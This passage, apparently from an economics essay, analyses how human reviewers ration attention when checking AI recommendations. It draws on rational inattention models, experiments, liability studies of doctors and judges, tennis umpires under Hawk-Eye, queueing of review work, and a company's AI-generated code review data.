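| Claims wrongly paid | 2.8% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| Claims wrongly refused | 9.1% | 2.2% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| All wrong decisions | 11.9% | 6.0% | 26.9% | 13.4% |

The machine halves the number of wrong decisions in both situations. With ample time, it also reduces her effort by more than a third. Under time pressure without the machine, she pays only 7% of claims and hardly looks before refusing the rest. With the machine, she knows which half of the claims have a valid policy. Those claims have a 60% chance of being payable, so she looks at them and pays 72% of them. Her effort rises by more than half, but she also wrongly pays five times as many claims, so an insurer that worried mainly about wrong payments could mistakenly conclude that the machine had made her careless.

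In this example, the machine increases her effort when the attention cost is between about 215 and 617. Above that range, she looks at nothing, with or without the machine.

Boyacı and colleagues also cover an AI that recommends an answer to the whole question and is sometimes wrong, rather than a machine that gives a perfect answer to half of it. The person's behaviour depends only on her attention cost and on her beliefs before and after the machine's input, so the same formulas apply once Bayes' rule accounts for the machine's errors. The researchers also let her distrust the machine and move her belief only part of the way towards the correct one. Accuracy still never falls, but she can reject more good cases than she did without the machine, because a negative result is no longer conclusive and may only make her doubt a case she would have accepted. Overall accuracy also never falls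 in a further version that lets her declare a case inconclusive.

The guarantee only compares a person who has the AI with one who does not, and it depends on the form of the attention cost. If checking has a fixed cost, the officer's decisions can get worse when the AI improves, because she stops checking abruptly rather than gradually.

The model also assumes that taking in the machine's result takes no effort. This is plausible for a yes or no but less so for a probability. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) discusses a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) of radiologists who received AI probabilities and knew that these were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the disease was present. Many radiologists still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. The 2026 paper suggests that people find probabilities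 hard to process and fall back on crude rules, and it models this difficulty as an attention cost. Such a cost would explain why the radiologists ignored the AI, but not why they took the trouble to form their own judgments, since the theory predicts that people will follow an accurate AI when attention takes effort. Overconfidence explains their behavior at least as well.

### Do people look harder when more is at stake?

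Economists can test the theory without knowing anybody's attention cost. Caplin and Dean (2015) derived two conditions that a person's choices must meet if she chooses information optimally, whatever its cost. The first is that she acts sensibly on what she has learned. The second is that she could not do better overall by swapping her attention between tasks, for instance by moving a careful look from a low-stakes task to a high-stakes one and a less careful look the other way.

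In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) added a stricter condition that holds only if capacity is fixed, as Sims originally assumed. The condition is that a person could never have done better on one task by using the kind of attention she used on another. They applied this condition to earlier experiments that varied the reward for a correct answer.

In one experiment by Dean and Neligh, participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. Both were equally likely. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, with each point worth a 1% chance of a fixed cash prize.

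| Reward for a correct answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% |
| 40 points | 71% |
| 70 points | 72% |
| 95 points | 75% |

Participants earned an average of 3.34 points when a correct answer was worth 5. They would have earned 3.55 if they had looked as closely as they did when it was worth 40, so this was effort withdrawal on a small scale. Their choices satisfied Caplin and Dean's two conditions and violated the stricter one, which suggests that they acted as if they were weighing the effort of looking closely against the reward.

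Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the other tasks. When participants had to say which shape appeared most often on a screen, the data rejected fixed capacity at all four levels of difficulty. In an experiment by Dewan and Neligh, where participants counted balls for prizes of $10 and $20, the data rejected it at both prize levels. When participants counted correct equations, they also did better for higher rewards, but the violation of fixed capacity was not statistically significant. They were already right more than 80% of the time for very small rewards, so they had little room to improve.

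Judging the size of an angle was an exception. Higher rewards often did not improve performance, and the data gave no strong evidence against fixed capacity. People may quickly reach the limit of what they can see in an angle, after which more effort doesn't help. Reviewers could reach a similar limit in detecting an AI's errors, and beyond it a larger penalty for missed errors would not lead them to find more.

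These experiments support the idea that people ration attention according to the reward for it. They are weaker evidence about the claims officer's situation, because the two answers in the ball task were equally likely, whereas an officer reviewing accurate AI looks for errors that are almost never there. The participants also worked only briefly on unfamiliar tasks, and Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly, since they have had time to learn what is worth looking at. On that view, an officer with 500 claims a month should fit the theory better than the participants did.

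Evidence about AI advice supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), drawing on work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), describes overreliance on AI as often a rational trade-off between costs and benefits. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives such a trade-off for a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. Because solving it takes effort, the person may accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more likely to be right.

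If overreliance is a trade-off, an explanation of the AI's answer should reduce it when the explanation makes errors easier to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues titled their paper *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, but other studies cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* found that explanations do not reliably help people judge when to trust an AI and can make overreliance worse. One study, on spotting disinformation, found that written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. The effort-choice account is consistent with both results, since a fluent explanation may make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. The account would be stronger if researchers measured beforehand how much effort checking takes and predicted which explanations would help.

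### Objections to Shannon's measure

A model can assume that attention takes effort without measuring attention by entropy, and several experiments suggest that entropy is the wrong measure for some tasks.

Entropy ignores how similar two possibilities are. Measuring effort by entropy therefore implies that telling 49 red balls from 51 is exactly as hard as telling 10 from 90, which is plainly false for anyone looking at a screen. It also implies that a reviewer would spot a payment of 1,010 instead of 1,001 as easily as a payment of 90,000.

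A second problem with the entropy cost is that it predicts people will be equally accurate whether a signal appears in a likely or an unlikely place. In an experiment by Shaw and Shaw (1977), people made larger errors when the signal appeared in an unusual place. An officer who knows that the AI's errors are usually in dates will therefore probably miss an error in the policyholder's name more often than the theory predicts.

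Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that entropy is a benchmark and suits some situations better than others. It assumes that people can get information in whatever form is most useful to them. Somebody who could ask an expert which colour was more common would find a 49–51 split no harder to judge than a 10–90 split, but somebody who has to scan a screen cannot ask. Reviewing AI output falls between these two cases. An officer with a good search tool can look up the one clause that matters, while an officer with a 60-page scanned policy has to read until she finds it.

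A more serious difficulty for highly accurate AI is that the theory lowers the cost of a check as errors become rarer, even though the officer takes just as long to read the policy. Her usual check removes 0.229 units of uncertainty when the AI errs in 10% of claims and only 0.042 units when it errs in 1%. At an attention cost of 62.5 per unit, the same reading would therefore cost her 14.3 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. As a result, the theory probably underestimates how soon reviewers give up checking. If the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the highest attention cost at which the officer still looks falls by only a third, from 54 to 36, while the highest fixed cost at which a check is still worthwhile falls by nine-tenths.

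The theory also overstates how strongly people respond to the stakes, at least in the ball task. With equally likely answers, it predicts that the odds of a correct answer will be e^(B/λ) to 1. Participants' success rate of 67% for a reward of 5 points implies an attention cost, λ, of about 7 points. With that attention cost, they should have been right more than 99% of the time for 40 points, but they were right only 71% of the time. Matching their success rate at 95 points would require an attention cost of about 87 points. Some of the discrepancy may come from pooling people with very different attention costs, but pooling seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

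Economists have responded with more general cost functions, and *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) lists several families of them. One family, posterior-separable costs, depends on how far a person's beliefs move but need not measure that movement by entropy. Another has a constant marginal cost of information. Hébert and Woodford (2019) and Morris and Strack (2019) relate the cost to the effort of collecting evidence piece by piece, which is closer to what someone does when reading a file.

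Most of the qualitative results hold even when the cost of information does not follow entropy. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, almost any model of costly information implies that people respond more to the facts when the stakes are higher. Constant beliefs require that people can freely choose what kind of information to get, but do not require an entropy cost. The logit formula and the exact threshold of 1/(1 + e^(B/λ)) do require one.

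An employer setting penalties would therefore be unwise to rely on that threshold. At an attention cost of 62.5, doubling the officer's penalty to 500 would lower the threshold from 1.8% to 0.03%, and she would start to look at claims from an AI that errs only once in 1,000. If checking has a fixed cost, doubling the penalty would halve her threshold, from 2.5% to 1.25%, and she would still not read claims from an AI that errs in 1% of them. In the ball task, a reward 19 times as large raised the share of correct answers by eight percentage points, which gives little reason to expect the larger drop in the threshold.

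## Unequal blame for wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring

Few employers punish wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly deferring to it equally. If the claims officer pays a claim on the AI's advice and the policy turns out not to cover it, she can point to the recommendation. If she refuses a valid claim that the AI wanted to pay, the policyholder complains, and she has to explain why she thought she knew better. Unequal blame affects both how sure she must be before she overrides the AI and whether she bothers to check.

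### How sure the reviewer must be

Suppose the officer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability P. Approving it costs her P·B_d on average and rejecting it costs (1 − P)·B_o, so she does better to reject if

P > B_o/(B_o + B_d).

With a penalty of 250 for either mistake, the reviewer needs to be more than 50% sure that the AI is wrong before she overrides it. If the penalty for wrongly overriding rises to 1,000 and the penalty for wrongly deferring stays at 250, she needs to be more than 80% sure.

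With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the same increase raises her checking threshold from 4.9% to about 11.4%. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of 10,000 claims. Her checks would raise 400 genuine alarms and 190 false ones, so the AI would be wrong in 68% of the claims that raise an alarm. That was enough for her to override the AI when the penalties were equal, but now she needs 80%. She would approve the claim despite the alarm, so the check could not change her decision and would be useless even if it took no effort.

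The insurer might have raised the penalty to protect policyholders from wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal costs the insurer 250, the higher penalty saves it 47,500 on the 190 false alarms, but it also pays 400 bad claims that the reviewer would have caught, at a cost of 4 million. Because a bad claim costs it 10,000 and a wrongful refusal costs it 250, the insurer would itself favor overriding the AI whenever the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds 2.4%.

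*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this kind of blame. The decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky action, as a judge does when deciding whether to jail or release a defendant. The penalty for a mistake is larger if she went against the algorithm's recommendation. For the officer, a basic penalty of 250 and an extra 750 for going against the AI would give the B_o of 1,000. She would then need to be 80% sure the AI was wrong before overriding it, whether it had recommended paying the claim or refusing it.

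McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why wrongly overriding a recommendation may be worse for a reviewer than wrongly deferring to it. Going against a recommendation may trigger an audit or a backlash. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure both from the recommended action. Reviewers could therefore dread wrongly overriding more, even if their employer punishes both mistakes equally.

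In their model, the decision-maker follows the algorithm too often and so wastes what she knows about the case. She gets that knowledge without effort, but the officer has to work for hers and will not collect it if she expects to ignore it.

### When the reviewer can settle a doubt

Rational inattention gives a very different answer. In the logit model with unequal penalties, the officer looks only if

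q > (1 − e^(−B_o/λ)) / (e^(B_d/λ) − e^(−B_o/λ)).

These figures are calculated from that model, not measured. With an attention cost of 62.5, raising the penalty for wrongly overriding (B_o) from 250 to 1,000 moves the threshold only from 1.80% to 1.83%, and no larger penalty would move it noticeably further. Halving the penalty for wrongly deferring (B_d) from 250 to 125 raises the threshold to 13.3%.

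B_o has so little effect because the officer in this model can obtain conclusive evidence. When the penalty for wrongly overriding rises, she keeps examining suspicious claims until she is almost certain. At a penalty of 1,000, only about one in nine million of her rejections would be wrong. She can reach this certainty at low cost because an accurate AI leaves little uncertainty to remove. At an error rate of 5%, learning the truth about every claim would cost her 12.4 per claim, whatever the penalties. She would catch about 65% of the AI's errors whether B_o was 250 or 1,000.

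The reviewer cannot avoid B_d, the penalty for wrongly deferring, by approving everything unread. If she does that, wrongly deferring is the only mistake she can make, so B_d is her only reason to look.

With the fixed check, she can lower her 2% false-alarm rate only by taking an independent second look after an alarm. If she does, the same increase in B_o raises her threshold from 3.3% to just 3.5%.

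| B_d | B_o | Certainty needed to override | Threshold, one look | Threshold, second look after an alarm | Threshold, logit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 50% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 1.80% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 80% | 11.4% | 3.5% | 1.83% |
| 125 | 250 | 67% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 13.3% |

Harsh blame for overriding therefore does the most harm when a reviewer cannot settle a doubt. An officer who suspects that an invoice is false can phone the garage to check. An officer who thinks an exclusion probably applies but finds the clause ambiguous may read it five times without becoming surer. Lower blame for deferring does harm in both cases.

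### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Most of the evidence on which error draws more blame in practice comes from medicine. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 to act as potential jurors. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

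Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023. The table sorts the American ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | 2020, AI had advised it | 2020, AI had advised the other dose | 2023, AI had advised it | 2023, AI had advised the other dose |
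|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, the AI's agreement with the doctor added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added 0.68. In 2023, the AI's agreement added 0.42 points. Jurors may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies recruited through different survey companies, so the fall could partly reflect who took part.

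Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. On average, these physicians gave a rating of 6.03 to a doctor who accepted AI advice to give the standard dose and 5.31 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice received statistically equivalent ratings in all the 2023 samples. Rejecting that advice meant giving the standard treatment, which seems to have roughly offset the blame for overruling the AI.

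Ratings of reasonableness don't convert easily into B_o and B_d. In a later study, Bernstein and colleagues asked people for something closer to a verdict. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, which in one case was bleeding in the brain.

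| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

A radiologist who wrongly overrode the AI lost the lawsuit about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for one who wrongly deferred to it. The harm was the same in each case, so these shares give a rough idea of the relative blame. If lawsuits were the only concern, a radiologist would need to be 60% sure that the AI was wrong before overruling it. This is a much smaller distortion than the fourfold difference in the officer's example.

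Bernstein presents telling jurors the AI's error rates as a way to protect radiologists who contradict the AI, and Brown University reports that doing so did lower perceived liability. But it also protected radiologists who had missed the same bleed as the AI, reducing the share of jurors who sided with the patient from a half to a third. In the model, this lowers B_d and therefore the incentive to look.

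Both research teams asked people to judge alone after reading a short text, whereas a real jury would hear experts for each side and deliberate. Most malpractice cases also settle before reaching a jury, as Tobia and colleagues point out. In addition, the studies assume that a patient was harmed. A radiologist who wrongly reports a bleed that the AI correctly ruled out may cause only an unnecessary follow-up scan, and few people would sue over that. Radiologists therefore have to worry mostly about being blamed for missed disease, which encourages them to agree when the AI reports disease but gives them little reason to agree when it reports none.

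### Does accountability make people more careful?

Experiments on accountability, in which people expect to justify their performance, give mixed results. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) among the studies in which accountability improved performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often. That may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. If so, an employer could not produce the same behaviour by announcing that it will hold people to account.

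Public scrutiny has made judges defer more to an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail decisions by judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. A judge who releases somebody against such a recommendation risks a damaging headline, so scrutiny probably increased the blame judges expected for overriding far more than the blame they expected for deferring.

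People can also defer for reasons unrelated to blame. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. They may have feared criticism for overruling the AI, or thought it was more likely to be right.

### Umpires who can be overruled

Professional tennis is a rare setting where mistakes can be measured before and after the blame for them changed. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed, began reviewing calls at top men's tournaments in 2006. Umpires call the ball in or out without seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment. A player can then challenge the call, and a large screen shows the crowd whether the umpire was right. The machine therefore checks the human, which is the reverse of the claims officer's situation.

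In tennis, correcting a wrong "out" call is more awkward than correcting a wrong "in" call. The out call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. Correcting a wrong in call made during a rally settles who won the point. An umpire who wants to avoid an argument should therefore call more close balls in.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues found that tennis umpires made more wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls when Hawk-Eye review was available. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, the latest version of their paper, compares seven tournaments without review and 28 with it. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. This shift is statistically significant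 in the full sample, but it is about a third smaller and no longer significant when the comparison is limited to events observed both with and without review.

A similar pattern appears within matches. Umpires became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed a wrong "out" call, and less likely to after it reversed a wrong "in" call. The response to a wrong "out" call was about 9 percentage points stronger per reversal. Players choose which calls to challenge, so this evidence is only suggestive.

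In an earlier version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog and colleagues used a model of umpires with limited attention to estimate that umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. For an umpire who had previously minded wrong "in" and "out" calls equally, this would raise the certainty needed to call a ball out from 50% to 58%. The estimate assumes that umpires' dislike of being overruled caused the change. The latest version lists other possible causes, such as learning from the corrections, and says that the data cannot separate them.

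Almog and colleagues also looked for signs that umpires had become lazy because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes, and found none. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, umpires' initial mistake rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a statistically insignificant difference. The rate fell by 2.3 points on non-serve shots, which average 83 km/h. On serves, which average 150 km/h, it did not change overall, but it rose by 7.3 points for those within 20 mm of the line.

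This fits the contrast between the fixed check and the logit model. On a slower shot, an umpire can probably see more by concentrating harder. On a very close serve, he may already be at the limit of what he can see, as people seemed to be when judging angles in the experiments that Caplin and colleagues analysed. If so, blame can only move his errors from one kind to the other. However, the evidence that serves and other shots differ is weak, because Almog and colleagues did not establish a statistical difference between them.

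The officer sees the AI's answer first, so she can avoid every disagreement by copying it. The umpire has to call the ball before he knows what Hawk-Eye will show, so he can reduce the risk of a reversal only by looking harder or by favouring one kind of call. Fear of being contradicted by a machine could therefore make an umpire more careful and a reviewer less careful.

### When the reviewer takes the blame for the machine

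Reviewers sometimes take the blame for accepting an AI's mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

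Some doctors expect to be blamed. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a psychiatrist imagined a colleague who trusts an AI's assessment of a patient who then dies by suicide. "It's still the psychiatrist's fault", the psychiatrist said. Other doctors worried about the consequences of disagreeing with the AI. The mock jurors' verdicts suggest that both fears are reasonable. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the jurors still sided with the patient, only slightly fewer than when there was no AI.

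If the officer can find the errors, blaming her for accepting them makes her more careful. With B_d at 1,000 and B_o at 250, she needs only a 20% chance that the AI is wrong to override it. Her threshold falls from 4.9% to 1.2%. She would override more correct recommendations, but the insurer would welcome the change because escaped errors cost it much more.

The outcome is different if she can't find the AI's errors. At the 9% detection rate that Huang and colleagues inferred for one clinician, a penalty of 1,000 leaves her threshold at about 10.5%. If the AI errs in 5% of claims, she approves them all unread and expects to lose 50 on each. The blame then makes the job worse for her without improving accuracy, and an insurer that believes it has made somebody responsible may be slower to look for a better safeguard. An employer therefore needs to know the detection rate before raising B_d.

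### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet a stated condition. For a reviewer, the condition could be that she followed the AI, that she overrode it in good faith, or that she checked.

Protecting those who follow the AI lowers B_d. If it falls to zero, the officer has no reason to look at any claim. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides field evidence on the effects of partial protection. Kentucky judges setting bail already had access to an algorithm that predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. The algorithm still calculated risk the same way, so if recommendations affected judges only by informing them about risk, this one should have had no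 effect.

Lenient bail decisions rose by about 50% for the low- and moderate-risk groups. Part of that rise may have come from the new policy requiring judges to consider predictions that some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the change. After allowing for this, she attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it. The data fit that explanation but do not measure blame, and some judges may have taken the recommendation as an instruction.

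Protecting those who override lowers B_o. Cutting B_o from 250 to 50 would lower the officer's threshold from 4.9% to 3.0%. But if B_o fell to zero, she could reject every claim unread without risk, so this protection needs a condition, such as requiring a written reason that somebody reads.

Protecting officers who checked is the most attractive of the three options in theory. If the officer faces no penalty for either mistake once she shows that she did the check, her threshold for checking falls to 2%, because spending 5 on the check removes an expected loss of 250q. But she still wouldn't check an AI that errs in 1% of claims. The insurer would also need proof of the check, and an officer who had that proof would lose nothing by having checked badly.

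Mock jurors already seem to apply an informal version of this rule. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment from March 2026 in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's warning already in view, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it before the AI gave its result and again afterwards. A reading recorded before the reviewer sees the AI's answer is better evidence of effort than a click on an approval button.

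A double reading protects a radiologist who overrides the AI. AJMC (2026), a health-care publication, notes that nobody yet knows whether it also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality. This second case matters more for reviewers who approve nearly everything.

### Escalation as a third choice

An employer can also let the reviewer pass a doubtful case to somebody else. Suppose the officer can send a claim to a specialist who always decides correctly, that nobody blames her for escalating, and that the paperwork and delay are as bad for her as 10 units of blame. With B_d at 250 and B_o at 1,000, she does best to escalate whenever she thinks the AI has between a 4% and a 99% chance of being wrong about a claim.

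When an alarm comes from an AI that errs in 5% of claims, she now sends the claim to the specialist instead of ignoring the alarm. Her checking threshold falls from 11.4% to 2.7% and no longer depends on B_o, because she almost never has to override the AI herself. The specialist receives 590 of the 10,000 claims, and 400 of those are wrong, so the specialist has good reason to read them closely.

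Escalation removes the harm from unequal blame but leaves the original problem. If the AI errs in only 1% of claims, the officer is still below her threshold and has no alarms to escalate. The insurer cannot fix this by making escalation effortless. If escalating meant a loss to her of 2 per claim, she would do better to escalate everything unread than to approve it unread, which has an average loss of 2.5. The specialist would then face the same long queue the officer had, in which 99% of the recommendations are right.

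McLaughlin and Spiess analyse a related option in which the algorithm can return "don't know". The decision-maker then learns that the case is uncertain, and she faces no extra blame because she has no recommendation to go against. They show in an example that this can improve decisions more when people fear going against the algorithm than when they do not. It would also show the officer which claims have a high enough chance of error to be worth reading.

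## Workload and what reviewers learn about the AI's error rate

So far the claims officer has dealt with one claim at a time and has known the AI's error rate. In a real job, other claims are waiting, so every minute she spends on one delays the rest, and she has to decide without being sure of the error rate.

### The price of a minute in a busy queue

Suppose a check takes six minutes, and the officer weighs the complaints and pressure from her manager at 0.05 for each minute a claim waits. If nothing is waiting, she weighs a check at the usual 5, and her threshold is 2.5%. With ten claims in the queue, a six-minute delay to each adds 3, and the threshold rises to 8/200, or 4%. With 30 claims, it is 7%. If the AI errs in 5% of claims, she will check a claim when ten others are waiting but approve it unread when 30 are.

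The insurer has much less reason to change its mind. If it puts the same value on delay, its threshold with 30 claims waiting is 14/8,000, or about 0.18%.

*Queue & AI* generalises this to a team that handles a stream of AI drafts. Let θ be the congestion cost, meaning what an hour of review costs by delaying other work. The team's threshold for checking a draft is then

θκ/B_d,

where κ is still the average time needed to find an error. Above the threshold, review time follows the same logarithmic rule as in the search model. Doubling the congestion cost doubles the threshold and takes about 0.7κ off the time spent on each draft that she still checks.

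The congestion cost depends on how busy the team is. If a tasks arrive per hour at random times, each takes τ hours of attention on average, and s is the average of the squared times, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait as

W = a·s / (2(1 − aτ)).

The product aτ is the share of time the team is busy. Bartolucci and Vivo set θ equal to the increase in W per extra unit of attention, multiplied by the arrival rate and the cost of waiting. They hold s fixed, so the increase in W is proportional to 1/(1 − aτ)². All else equal, an extra minute of review adds 25 times as much waiting cost for a team that is busy 90% of the time as for one that is busy half the time.

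Review also affects how busy the team is. Longer checks take more time, but shorter ones let through more errors that the team has to repair later. In equilibrium, the review and repair work that results from θ keeps the team just busy enough to produce the same θ.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two mixes of drafts, one riskier than the other. In both, 0.75 tasks arrive per hour, finding an error takes half an hour on average, and repairing one that escapes takes an hour and a half. The penalty is 2 for an escaped error and 0.5 for an hour of waiting. The AI error rates, review times and escape rates in the table are calculated from their formulas.

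| | Ordinary drafts | Riskier drafts |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 40% | 69% |
| Congestion cost (θ) | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Threshold for checking a draft | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Average review time | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Share of the team's time in use | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 106 minutes |
| Escape rate | 9% | 32% |

The team spends a third less time reviewing, even though the drafts are wrong far more often. If the congestion cost had stayed at 0.43, the escape rate could not have risen above 10.6%, because reviewers would have checked every riskier draft until the chance of a remaining error fell to that level. The queue therefore accounts for nearly all of the extra errors.

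The AI in this example is much less accurate than the one the claims officer reviews, and the model has not been fitted to data. The model can also have more than one equilibrium, and a team might get stuck in one where hasty review creates so many repairs that nobody has time to review properly. Bartolucci and Vivo report only the least congested equilibrium, and they note that a higher arrival rate will plausibly, but not always, raise the congestion cost.

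AI can also lengthen a queue while reducing the average work per task, because rare, long repairs greatly increase s. In another of their examples, a task takes one hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of review plus a 15% chance of a repair that averages two hours and 20 minutes, for an average of 0.85 hours. Yet tasks wait longer with AI unless more than about 0.76 arrive per hour, and a manager who sees only the average time per task would miss the longer waits.

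### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a software company where AI sharply increased the amount of work to check. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

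Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
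| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest without it. Whether they trusted AI seems to have mattered less. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

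The company caused part of the decline when, late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers may also have read code that they approved silently. The data therefore fit the queueing model but cannot show how much individual reviewers reduced their effort.

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Within a week of merging their AI-authored code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same place than after merging other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were therefore more active overall, without a noticeable shift toward repairs.

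These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are much weaker evidence about whether reviewers still find errors, because nobody knows how many errors there were before review. Suppose that 10% of changes are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. The escape rate, the share of all changes that are wrong and pass review, is then 2%. If better AI tools cut the error rate to 2% and reviewers stop looking altogether, the escape rate is still 2%, so the share of reversals may not change. AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch.

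Counting reversals also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed and errors that a developer corrects without undoing the original change. A security flaw can go unnoticed in a program for years. To find out what human review still contributes, the company would have to test reviewers on changes with known errors.

### Errors that nobody sees

An officer who approves claims without reading them gets no evidence from the claims themselves about how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it errs in 4% of claims, but she believes the figure is 1%. She loses an average of 10 per claim by not checking, while checking would cost her a total of 7 per claim. She would have to check claims to discover this, but she doesn't because she believes errors are too rare to justify it.

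If she instead overestimates the AI's error rate, she'll discover the mistake by checking. If she believes the AI errs in 4% of claims and the true figure is 1%, she checks all 500 claims in a month, expects to find 16 errors and finds about four. Within a few months she'll know that she can check less.

She can also learn about errors from complaints, but these are a misleading sample, because a policyholder whose valid claim she refused will probably complain, while one she overpaid has no reason to.

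Reviewers who see only some outcomes may not learn the AI's error rate. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model a person who supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The machine is either better or worse than she is at recognising the disease, and she doesn't know which. In each case she forms her own opinion, sees the machine's recommendation and orders a biopsy if the disease seems likely enough. Only when she orders one does she learn whether the disease was present and revise her belief about the machine.

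The invented figures below show how this can go wrong. A better machine recommends a biopsy for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. The figures are 70% and 30% for a worse machine, and 80% and 20% for the doctor's own judgement. While she follows the machine, each biopsy that finds the disease multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and each needless biopsy multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third.

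If 10% of patients have the disease, the better machine recommends 90 justified biopsies and 90 needless ones per thousand patients. The doctor's confidence in it falls, and she goes back to her own judgement. She then orders some biopsies that the machine advised against, sees that it was often right, and starts to follow it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief can swing back and forth like this forever. With these figures, this happens whenever at most about 33% of patients have the disease.

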